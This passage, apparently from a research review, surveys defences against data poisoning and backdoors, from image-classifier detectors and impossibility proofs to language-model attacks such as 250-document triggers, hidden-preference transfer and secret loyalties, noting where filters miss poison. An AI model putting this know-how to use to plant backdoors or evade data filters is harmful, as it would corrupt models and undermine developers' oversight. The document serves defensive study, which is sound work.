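At 30 per class, the number of trusted images needed also grows with the number of classes, from 300 for CIFAR-10 to 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which is 6% of that dataset. Detection got worse with very few trusted images. SCR worked on four networks, with average true positive rates of at least 98.9%, but all four were convolutional and trained on small images.

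These limits are common in the field. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, though the review's introduction and conclusion differ on whether they were tested only on those datasets. About 20% of the papers used the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

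Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, and found that results on one dataset did not reliably predict results on another. The defence Metasift reduced the attack success rate to below 1% on ImageNet while keeping clean accuracy at about 71%, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 12%. They used each defence's default settings, so tuning might have improved the results, although a defender who does not know the attack has little basis for choosing other settings.

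The results also depend partly on chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one patch attack on CIFAR-100 ten times, and for more than half of the defences the remaining attack success rate varied considerably between runs. Yang and colleagues report only averages over their repeated runs and describe the variation as small.

CT's scores differ so much between two studies that reading only one would give the wrong idea of how dependable it is. Gao and colleagues tested CT against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and it caught 93% of the poisoned samples. Yang and colleagues used the same dataset and type of network, and it caught none. The poisoning rates differed, at 0.3% and 1% respectively, and other details of the attack and the detector may have differed too.

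Gao and colleagues also found that CT caught only 12% of the poison from Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needed just 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Telltale caught 96% but also flagged about 300 clean images (a false positive rate of 0.61%), so its precision was only about 7%.

Most datasets that a developer checks are probably not poisoned, so false alarms on clean data matter a great deal. When Gao and colleagues ran three detectors on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Telltale flagged 1.2% of the images, CT 6.6% and ASSET 37%. SCR, in its own tests, flagged no images in any of the three unpoisoned datasets.

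All the datasets in the SCR comparison have classes of equal size before the attack, which is rare in practice. *RPP* tested detectors on versions of CIFAR-10 with one large class and nine small ones. At an imbalance ratio of 2, the large class had twice as many images as each of the others. At 100, it had 5,000 images and the others about 50 each. The attacker relabelled images from the small classes as members of the large one. The table averages the true and false positive rates over ten attacks. The last row is the paper's own detector, which adds random noise to an image and flags it if the model's prediction changes unusually little.

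| Detector | Imbalance ratio 2 | Imbalance ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral test | 42.6 / 6.5 | 24.0 / 7.6 |
| Activation clustering | 37.0 / 18.4 | 14.8 / 2.3 |
| CT | 74.8 / 13.3 | 3.7 / 6.5 |
| TED | 88.0 / 12.3 | 59.9 / 18.5 |
| RPP | 91.2 / 10.8 | 71.3 / 13.2 |

Every detector caught less poison at the higher ratio. The paper attributes much of the decline to statistics that depend on whole classes or the whole dataset. The large class dominates these statistics, while estimates from the small classes are noisy. SCR might have the same trouble, because it screens by comparing shifts between classes, and a shift estimated from 50 images can look strong by chance.

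RPP, SCR and Telltale each had the highest average true positive rate in the comparison run by their own designers. Those designers chose the attacks, poisoning rates and rival detectors, and SCR's comparison included neither Telltale nor TED. RPP's designers also tested it against two attacks that take its scoring rule into account. On balanced CIFAR-10, RPP caught 99.7% of the poison from one attack and 90.0% from the other, with false positive rates of 15.9% and 6.8%. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it caught 71.0% and 61.8%. RPP's designers do not claim that it would withstand every attacker who knows how it works.

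## Whether a backdoor can be told apart from an ordinary feature

Every detector described so far assumes something about poison, for instance that it shifts representations in a common direction or forms a compact cluster. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that any detector must make some assumption of this kind. A trigger is a pattern that predicts a label, as is any ordinary feature a classifier learns, such as a cat's whiskers, and nothing in the data marks the trigger as malicious.

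### Two identical datasets

Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 pictures labelled "cat", and in 100 of them the cat wears a red hat. No other class contains hats. Some owners may have dressed up their cats and uploaded the pictures. Or an attacker may have edited hats into 100 ordinary cat pictures, skilfully enough to produce exactly the same files, and may plan to add hats to pictures of dogs later.

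A detector that receives only the dataset gets the same input whether the hats are natural or added by an attacker. It computes the same representations and neighbourhoods, so it flags the hats with the same probability *q* in both cases. It is therefore wrong with probability *q* when the hats are natural and 1 − *q* when an attacker added them. These error rates add up to 100% whatever statistic the detector uses, so it does no better than a coin toss.

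Khaddaj and colleagues built a version of this attack on ImageNet by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". Sometimes an attacker does not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. According to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), most kinds of planted trigger have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

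Robust statistics, the field behind SPECTRE, avoids the problem of telling backdoors from ordinary features by assuming that clean data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images, so some defences assume latent separability instead, and others assume that the trigger is small. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) assumes that training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. That can be false for a clean-label attack, because a poisoned image of a cat labelled "cat" is still useful for learning to recognise cats.

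Outside information can help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, point out that an attacker could take existing photographs of tables with pencils on them and relabel them "chair". The pencil then becomes a trigger, although the photographs themselves are unedited. A person looking at them can see that the labels are wrong, but not whether someone changed them on purpose.

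### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a hat". To measure its strength, they train many networks on random subsets of the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the average output on images with the feature, for networks whose training subset contained exactly *k* other images with it. The output is the network's raw score for the image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength is the gain from one more image:

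*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each additional picture makes the network noticeably better at recognising it, whereas "contains sky" is a weak feature.

The assumption is that if *p* training images contain the trigger, no other feature found in *p* images is as strong as the trigger when a training subset contains a fixed share, normally half, of the images with that feature. One argument for this is that a working backdoor must raise the model's output from low with no poisoned images to high with all *p*, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. Another is that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

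The detector works as follows.

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and record their outputs on every training image.
2. For each image *z*, fit a linear model that predicts the output on *z* from which images were in the training subset. This gives every training image a weight, which is roughly how much its presence raises the output on *z*.
3. Look for a group of images that raise each other's outputs. For each *z* in the group, take the average weight of the group's images and subtract the average weight of all the others, then add up the results.
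4. To find such a group, start from a random one and keep making the swap that increases this total most, until no swap helps. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120.
5. Score each image by how many of the final groups contain it, counting a group of size *k* as 1/*k*.
6. Delete the 10% of images with the highest scores and retrain.

The total in step 3 divided by the group's size approximates the strength of the feature the group shares. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the best group of their size if the linear models are accurate enough and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature. But the defender does not know how many images are poisoned, and finding the best group exactly is computationally intractable. The approximate search in steps 4 and 5 is not guaranteed to find the poisoned images.

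This method groups two images together if training on one changes the network's prediction for the other. Because it does not use distances between representations, it could in principle find poison that leaves no geometric trace.

### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

The table shows how well the scores ranked poisoned images above clean ones, and the attack success rate after each defence. In attacks 5 and 6, the attacker also distorted the images to make them harder to learn from.

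| Attack | Poisoning rate | AUC of scores | No defence | Spectral test | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relabelled | 1.5% | 0.943 | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2. Relabelled | 5% | 0.923 | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3. Relabelled | 1.5% | 0.744 | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4. Relabelled | 5% | 0.802 | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 5. Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 0.934 | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
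| 6. Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 0.932 | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 7. Clean-label | 5% | 0.911 | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 8. Clean-label | 10% | 0.955 | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The new detector made every backdoor nearly useless but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better against the first six attacks and lost less accuracy. It did worse only against the last two, where its own assumption is doubtful.

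With SPECTRE, which the table omits, the six attacks for which the paper gives a result still succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. SPECTRE did much better in most of Hayase and colleagues' own tests, so its performance evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

The scores were weakest in attacks 3 and 4. At an AUC of 0.744, deleting the highest-scoring 10% of images must have left at least a sixth of the poisoned images in the dataset, though too few to keep the backdoor working. Deleting 10% when 1.5% is poisoned also removes at least 8.6% of the clean images. Like the spectral test, the detector deletes a fixed share of the images even if none are poisoned.

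Attack 2 violated the assumption when Khaddaj and colleagues first trained on random halves of the data, because the measured strength of the trigger was essentially zero. Each half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the networks had learned the backdoor so thoroughly that one more made no difference. The output rises steeply at some smaller number of poisoned images, but the detector was measuring it where it had already levelled off. The AUC was only 0.609, even when they used the true list of poisoned images to calculate the strength. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.993, and the table uses that version. They diagnosed the problem by plotting the outputs on images they knew to be poisoned, which a defender cannot do.

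The method also requires a lot of compute. Each experiment took about a day on 16 GPUs, even though each small network trained in only about 40 seconds. The method is not feasible for large models because it would require training one 100,000 times.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, dispute the assumption itself. They tracked how quickly networks fit each CIFAR-10 image and found that the networks learn images with some kinds of trigger faster than clean images, and images with other kinds more slowly. This evidence is indirect, because strength as defined above depends on the effect of adding one more image, not on the speed of learning.

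Several backdoors in one dataset could be a bigger problem, since only one of them can be the strongest feature. Alex and colleagues planted seven at once in CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of the images. Against six existing defences, the attacks still succeeded 64% of the time on average. Their own defence lowered this to 8%, but it deletes 40% of the training set. They did not test the strongest-feature detector, whose many searches might find more than one poisoned group.

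### What the argument leaves open

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of the impossibility. The detector receives a dataset and the exact distribution of clean data. It must decide whether some of the samples have been replaced with draws from a second, unknown distribution that hardly overlaps with the first. If there are infinitely many possible samples, every detector has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. For images in CIFAR-10 format, a detector that is always at least 90% reliable would need a dataset of at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images.

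An example shows why the number is so large. Suppose clean images are drawn uniformly from an enormous set, and poisoned images are drawn uniformly from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of it. The poisoned images look like any other draws unless the dataset is large enough for the same image to appear twice. But a network could not learn which images belong to the secret thousandth either, so this poison would not plant a useful backdoor. The theorem still covers this case, because it requires only that poisoned data differ from clean data, not that the attack works.

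Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers. If the rule that defines the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn this way, and a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs as the attacker used could recover the rule by repeating the training. In tests on four language models, attacker and defender both reached 85% to 94% accuracy on an easy rule, and both stayed at about 50% on a hard one. However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are what a detector is meant to find.

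Cryptographic work such as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that someone who controls training can give certain models backdoors that no efficient test can detect. However, these results concern finished models rather than samples in a dataset.

The impossibility results therefore rule out a detector that works without assumptions, but a geometric detector still works when its assumption about the attack is true. SCR, for example, succeeded in Yang and colleagues' tests because the triggers left a common shift.

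They also do not show that an attacker can always avoid leaving a signature while keeping the same poisoning rate and success. In the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues, attacks that relabelled 5% of the images had success rates above 96%. Poisoning 5% without changing the labels or distorting the images looks far more natural, but it worked only 26% of the time.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate a similar trade-off for a single artificial neuron and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. An attacker who uses a hundredth as much poisoned data needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success if the neuron is linear, but only about 3.2 times as strong if it can learn a feature that responds to the trigger. Strength is measured relative to how much clean data vary in the trigger's direction, so a trigger hidden in a direction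 with a lot of natural variation must be larger.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical study of simple classifiers, finds that triggers work best in the direction where clean data vary least. Whitening makes a trigger in that direction especially easy to see. In the study, attack success also peaks at a certain trigger strength and then declines, so a stronger trigger may not always make up for fewer poisoned samples.

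The formulas from Seddik and Seddik also suggest how visible rare poison would be to a spectral test. The variance that poison adds to a class is roughly its share of the class times the square of the trigger's strength. When the attacker uses a hundredth of the poison, this variance stays the same with a linear neuron but falls tenfold with a neuron that learns features, which makes the poison somewhat harder to detect. However, the calculation describes inputs, and a trained network may strengthen the trigger in its representations.

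### Whether the defender needs to know intent

For many purposes, it does not matter whether someone planted a pattern in the data deliberately. A network that labels every image containing a hat as "cat" will misclassify dogs in hats either way. An attacker who discovers an accidental trigger, such as the one that the birthday-cake pictures in CC3M apparently created, can use it just as well as a planted one.

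Researchers on shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, have reached a similar view. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats triggers as deliberately added shortcuts and suggests using backdoor detectors to find accidental ones. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) recommends also using methods for shortcuts against backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) presents a defence for text based on this idea.

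A defender who takes this view has to decide whether the pattern should affect the label. The "tennis ball" class depends on tennis balls, so deleting every picture that contains one would destroy the class. A hat should not count as evidence of a cat, but the defender could correct that association by adding pictures of dogs in hats instead of deleting the cats. Intent matters more when a developer is deciding whether to keep buying data from a supplier, or whether to search the rest of that supplier's data for other triggers.

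### Filtering and robust training

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) avoid the question of intent by fixing in advance which changes to an input should leave its label the same. They call each such change a patch, and adding a hat could be one. Their attacker applies a patch to samples from one of two classes and labels them as the other.

They first show that such an attack is possible only if the model can classify clean data correctly and still have enough freedom, which they call memorization capacity, to give patched inputs the wrong label. If this capacity is zero for the allowed patches, no attack can meet their criteria for success, and if it is at least one, some attack can. For example, if clean data vary in only *s* of *d* dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least *d* − *s*. The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs does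 not grow with the amount of clean data, so their share can be tiny.

Manoj and Blum then prove that filtering and robust training are nearly equivalent tasks. Filtering means removing enough poison to make the remaining data safe for training, while robust training means using the poisoned data to produce a model that stays accurate under every allowed patch.

A defender who can filter can also train robustly, by training on the filtered data and penalising any error that a patch could cause. The proof covers datasets in which up to a third of the samples are poisoned, and it requires the filter to keep at least 90% of the clean ones. Conversely, a defender who can train robustly can also filter. A robust model gives a patched sample its true label, so the defender can use disagreements with the attacker's label to decide which samples to delete. This proof covers poisoning rates up to a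 sixth, and it requires a training method that tolerates twice the share of poison in the dataset. Manoj and Blum describe this factor of two as a limitation of their analysis.

Under these conditions, robust training is no way around the detection problem, because any method that achieves it also provides a filter.

The equivalence also requires the defender to know the set of allowed patches, and the hat example shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the attacker uses a trigger outside that set, the theorems give no protection. The poisoned samples must have wrong labels, which excludes clean-label attacks. There must also be enough clean data, and some model of the chosen type must classify all of it correctly. For filtering and robust training to be equally practical, the defender also needs an efficient way to minimise the worst error that any patch can cause. Such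 methods exist for some linear classifiers, but Manoj and Blum leave open how well the approach works for deep networks.

They also prove that, with enough data, a defender who trains this way will either get a robust model or have a training error that stays high, which shows that the dataset is corrupted. In their MNIST experiment, the error rose with the share of poisoned images. However, a high error is evidence only about the dataset as a whole and doesn't identify which images are poisoned.

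## Poisoned text in language models

Most of the detectors described so far search for poisoned images within a class, where poison often makes up a tenth or more of the samples. A language model's pretraining text has no classes, and an attacker may need to poison only a tiny share of it. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

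### Finding 250 documents

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Models trained on these documents produced gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by roughly 240 to 500 by the end of training, and a rise of 50 makes the output clearly worse. With 100 documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor.

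The number of documents an attacker needed stayed roughly constant as the training set grew, so the poisoned share shrank. The table shows what this would mean for a detector. The fourth column gives the distance between poisoned and clean documents, in standard deviations, at which Tran and colleagues' lemma guarantees that the spectral test works. The last column is calculated for poisoned documents of average length.

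| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Distance that guarantees spectral detection | Clean documents flagged at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 410 | 71,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 760 | 240,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1,400 | 830,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,900 | 1.5 million |

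The spectral test can succeed at shorter distances than these. But in the largest model's data, even poisoned documents 100 standard deviations from the rest would raise the variance in their direction by only about 1.6%, so the spectral test and k-means would almost certainly miss them.

A test for sparse neighbourhoods might do better, because a poisoned document would nearly always be the only one in its batch, as in CLIP. If such a test worked as well as SLOF did against the patch trigger in CLIP, it would catch about 240 of the 250 poisoned documents and flag about 390,000 clean ones. Deleting everything it flagged would remove only 0.25% of the training text. Even a much weaker filter might be enough, because catching 150 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for a reliable backdoor in these experiments. However, these estimates use error rates from images, and an attacker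 who expects a filter can write more documents.

A simple check for garbled text would probably catch many of the gibberish documents. Anthropic and its partners do not know whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. They call for defences that still work when the number of poisoned samples stays fixed as the dataset grows.

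### Early tests on program code

Five years earlier, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) had tried the older detectors on models of program code, with far more poison, in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*. They trained networks to predict a function's name from its code. Their triggers were lines of code that never run, either the same line every time or a randomly generated one. The models wrote names instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, so the detector had to search the whole dataset at once.

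The spectral test often missed the poison when it used only the top singular vector. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi suspected that a change to the structure of a program shifts its representation in several directions, so they scored each sample by

*s*(*x*) = ‖(R(*x*) − R̂)*V*ᵀ‖,

where the rows of *V* are the top *k* singular vectors. With *k* = 1, this gives the same ranking as the original test. They chose *k* = 10, although detection did not improve steadily as *k* grew.

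They also compared the encoder output, which summarises the whole function, with the context vectors, which emphasise the parts of the code that the network uses for each word of the name. The table shows the share of poisoned samples removed when the attacker always wanted the same name.

| Model and language | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Encoder output | Context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads code as a sequence, Java | Fixed | 1% | 99.6% | 0% |
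| Reads code as a sequence, Java | Random | 1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Reads code as a sequence, Python | Random | 1% | 99.8% | 35.7% |
| Reads the syntax tree, Java | Fixed | 1% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Reads the syntax tree, Java | Random | 1% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Reads the syntax tree, Java | Random | 5% | 6.0% | 96.0% |

The better representation depended on the model. In the last row, removing 96% of the poison left about 1,000 poisoned functions in the dataset, and the backdoor still worked 31.6% of the time after retraining. Even the 1% attacks on Java used nearly 5,000 poisoned functions, about 20 times as many samples as the 250 documents.

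In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned models that suggest how to complete a line of code. The models then recommended insecure settings, such as an outdated encryption mode. Programmers created the triggering situation themselves, so the attacker did not have to alter anyone's input later.

To test detection, Schuster and colleagues gave the defender the large advantage of access to the attacker's own poisoned files. Activation clustering still flagged 33.6% to 87.5% of clean samples while catching 73% to 100% of poisoned ones. The spectral test flagged 17.8% to 89.8% of clean samples and caught 39% to 100% of poisoned ones. In six of its eight trials, it flagged a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones, which is slightly worse than choosing at random.

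These results are much worse than Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's best ones. One possible reason is that the spectral test used only one singular vector here. Another is that the poisoned files were mostly ordinary code, so a representation of a long passage may contain little trace of the altered lines.

### Repeated phrases in poisoned responses

Detection is easier when the attacker wants the model to repeat a particular phrase. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, look for such phrases in the responses of a fine-tuning dataset. They use TF-IDF, which turns each response into a vector with one number per word. In its simplest form, the number is

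*n* × ln(*N*/*m*),

where *n* is how often the word occurs in the response, *N* is the number of responses and *m* is how many of them contain the word. A word therefore counts most if it is frequent in one response and rare in the others.

The method has four steps.

1. Give each prompt to a small reference model. Mark the sample as a suspect if any sentence of its response shares few word pairs with the reference model's answer.
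2. Turn the suspects' responses into TF-IDF vectors.
3. Use k-means to split the vectors into clusters, trying up to ten.
4. Treat the cluster with the largest average distance to its centre as clean, and delete the others.

Poisoned responses lie close together because they contain the same words. If every vector has length 1, two clean responses with no words in common are 1.41 apart. Two poisoned responses that share only a repeated sentence are 1.0 apart if that sentence accounts for half of each vector's squared length. If it accounts for only a tenth, they are 1.34 apart, hardly closer than the clean responses.

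Chen and colleagues tested the method on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, with poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. The triggers were rare words, combinations of interjections or a particular sentence structure. In the main tests, the method caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples with a false positive rate of 0%. Filtering reduced the success rate of the attacks on a fine-tuned Llama 2 model from 80–99% to 0%.

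The first step, comparing responses with the reference model, matters most when poison is rare. With 1% of a 10,000-sample dataset poisoned, clustering alone flagged 23% to 44% of the clean samples, depending on the trigger. At 2% and 5%, it flagged none. At 1%, the first step removed about 85% of the clean samples, which raised the poisoned share to about 6%. The full method then flagged no clean samples, although it caught only 65% of the poison with the rare-word trigger. Removing about 85% of the clean documents from the 13-billion-parameter model's training set would raise the share of 250 poisoned documents from 0.00016% to only about 0.001%.

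The method also raises false alarms on clean datasets. It flagged 4.7% and 0.04% of the samples in the two unpoisoned translation datasets, and 9.4% in the question-answering one. Step 4 is probably the cause, because it deletes every cluster except the loosest, even if all of them are clean.

These distances are computed from TF-IDF vectors of the text, not from learned representations, so a defender can compute them without training a model on the suspect data. The results therefore do not show that a language model's activations separate poisoned samples from clean ones. The method also would not suit an attack whose responses share no phrase.

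*GradSentry* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of detecting rare poison to comparing or clustering samples in a shared space, because the results depend on how many samples there are and how densely they lie. Its method scores each fine-tuning sample by the entropy of the largest singular values of that sample's gradient in the model's last layer. The entropy is high when the gradient is spread over many directions, and the method treats high-scoring samples as suspect. This avoids comparing gradients between samples, but the cutoff still comes from the distribution of scores across the dataset.

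### A probe that already has the labels

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) studies backdoors in language models that reason through a series of hidden vectors, called latent states, instead of writing out their steps. Parekh trained a probe, a linear classifier, on latent states labelled as triggered or clean. In a model with 124 million parameters, the probe separated the two perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, whether 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the training samples were poisoned. At 1%, the backdoor worked only 64% of the time.

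The 1% is the share of poisoned samples in the model's training data, not in the data that the probe sorted. The probe learned to recognise triggered states from labelled examples. A defender can produce such labels only if they know the trigger or have already found some poisoned samples. Parekh's attacker also controls the whole training process, not just some of the samples as a data poisoner would.

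A perfect score is also easier to reach than it seems, because each latent state in this model has 768 numbers, and a linear classifier can usually separate a few hundred points in that many dimensions even if their labels are random. The score shows a real difference between triggered and clean states only if it is measured on inputs that the classifier has not seen. Parekh's plots do support a real difference, since the two groups are visibly separate in two dimensions.

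Without labels, detection was much less reliable. On a model with 3 billion parameters, scoring states by their distance from the centre gave an AUC of 0.001, k-means gave 0.086, and a score based on the model's output weights gave 0.47. Parekh describes all three as failures near chance, but an AUC of 0.001 means flagging low scores would have worked almost perfectly on these inputs. As with LID in CLIP, a defender would not know whether to flag high or low scores.

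The spectral test can become less accurate when more of the training data is poisoned. On the smaller model, its AUC fell from 0.992 with 5% of the data poisoned to 0.587 with 10%. Parekh attributes the drop to the top singular vector, which at 10% separated inputs by the task's two ordinary answers instead of separating triggered inputs from clean ones. The SPECTRE paper had reported a similar problem in images.

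Parekh also offers a mathematical guarantee, but a weak one. The model scores each possible answer by multiplying the final latent state *h* by that answer's weight vector, and gives the answer with the highest score. Let *W*₁ be the weights for the attacker's answer and *W*₂ those for the ordinary answer, and let

*v* = *W*₁ − *W*₂.

*v* · *h* is positive when a triggered input produces the attacker's answer and negative when a clean input produces the ordinary answer. *v* therefore separates these two inputs, but it would also separate two clean inputs that produced the same two answers. The proposition guarantees that at least one triggered state and one clean state lie on opposite sides. The backdoor's other triggered states could still be thoroughly mixed with clean ones, and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's answer cannot use the proposition to find *v*.

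### A bias spread over ordinary answers

Poisoned data is hardest to filter when no single sample contains a trigger or a suspicious response. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday requests. The answers came from a language model with a hidden preference for a person, institution or country, and automated filters had removed open references to the preferred subject. The fine-tuned models often picked up the preference, even when they came from a different developer than the model that wrote the answers.

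Draganov and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1 mini a full description of the attack, including its target, and asked it to remove poisoned samples. It caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of them, although it had caught every poisoned sample in two earlier attacks. Comparing word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same dataset caught at most 5.4% of this attack's poisoned samples.

They also had the model paraphrase every answer. They describe the effect as marginal, but it varied widely. For each defence, the table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target when asked about its favourites. Removing a random 10% of samples is the comparison. Each test had about 50 questions, so differences of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

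| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Filter told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral test | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
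| Classifier trained on labelled poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Four of these defences use representations, and none of them stopped the attack. However, the experiment is a poor test of them because the representations came from a separate sentence encoder that had never trained on the poisoned data, so training could not have strengthened the poison's signal.

The other reason is that every sample in these datasets was poisoned. A test that looks for unusual samples has no clean majority to compare them with, and whatever samples it deletes, the rest are still 100% poisoned. The results therefore give little information about how these detectors would perform on a mixed dataset, especially with representations from the fine-tuned model.

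The attack's strength depends on the share of samples that are poisoned. Fine-tuning on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as using 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. In the result with 250 documents, by contrast, only the number of poisoned documents mattered. A plausible explanation is that clean text without a rare trigger does not teach the model to ignore that trigger, while clean answers do counteract a general preference.

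When an attacker has to poison a large share of the dataset, the poisoned samples are not rare, but each one may still contain too little evidence to identify it. For example, Draganov and colleagues trained the classifier in the last row of the table on labelled samples from the clean dataset and all four poisoned ones, and it identified the right dataset only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped only the attack that favoured Stalin.

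Over 1,000 samples, however, 30% accuracy would be about eight standard errors above guessing, so a developer with labelled examples of the attack might still recognise a poisoned batch. But the developer would rarely know the target in advance.

Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that the bias is a single shared direction. Draganov and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations when it wrote biased and unbiased answers, then added this vector to the model's activations as it wrote new data. These answers openly expressed the preference, but models trained on them named the target or something closely related at most 26% of the time. Other ways of constructing the vector might work better, and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning on the subtler data shifts the student's representations in a shared direction.

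Draganov and colleagues also questioned the trained models directly. A separate model flagged a problem in every test of the standard attack, but also in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. Questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking where data comes from and examining models after training, in addition to filtering.

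### What Forethought asks of data filters

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) sets out how researchers could test such a combination of defences. The research organisation is mainly concerned that an attacker could give a highly capable model a secret loyalty, which the model would then pass on to its successors. It wants filters that efficiently and reliably catch many kinds of poison without making the model less capable or raising more false alarms.

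Forethought proposes a contest between two teams to test whether a filter meets this standard. The defenders choose their filters and audits and keep them fixed while the attackers look for poison that gets past them. If the attackers succeed, their method stays fixed while the defenders improve theirs, and then the attackers try again. The attackers may add large amounts of data at any stage of training, practise against the filter and inspect the partly trained model. These conditions are much harder than those in most of the experiments on representations, where the attack was designed before the detector. Forethought hopes for defences that also work against attacks the defenders have not seen.

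If attackers can beat the filter only by practising against it, Forethought suggests that companies keep the filter's details secret from most staff. It also recommends extra checks on data generated partway through training, because someone with access to the partly trained model could tailor innocent-looking samples to it.

Forethought's preferred plan also requires companies to keep a tamper-proof record of everything a model trains on. Otherwise, an attacker could add data that bypasses the filter. If the filter misses something, auditors who notice suspicious behaviour in the finished model could also use the record to re-examine the training data.
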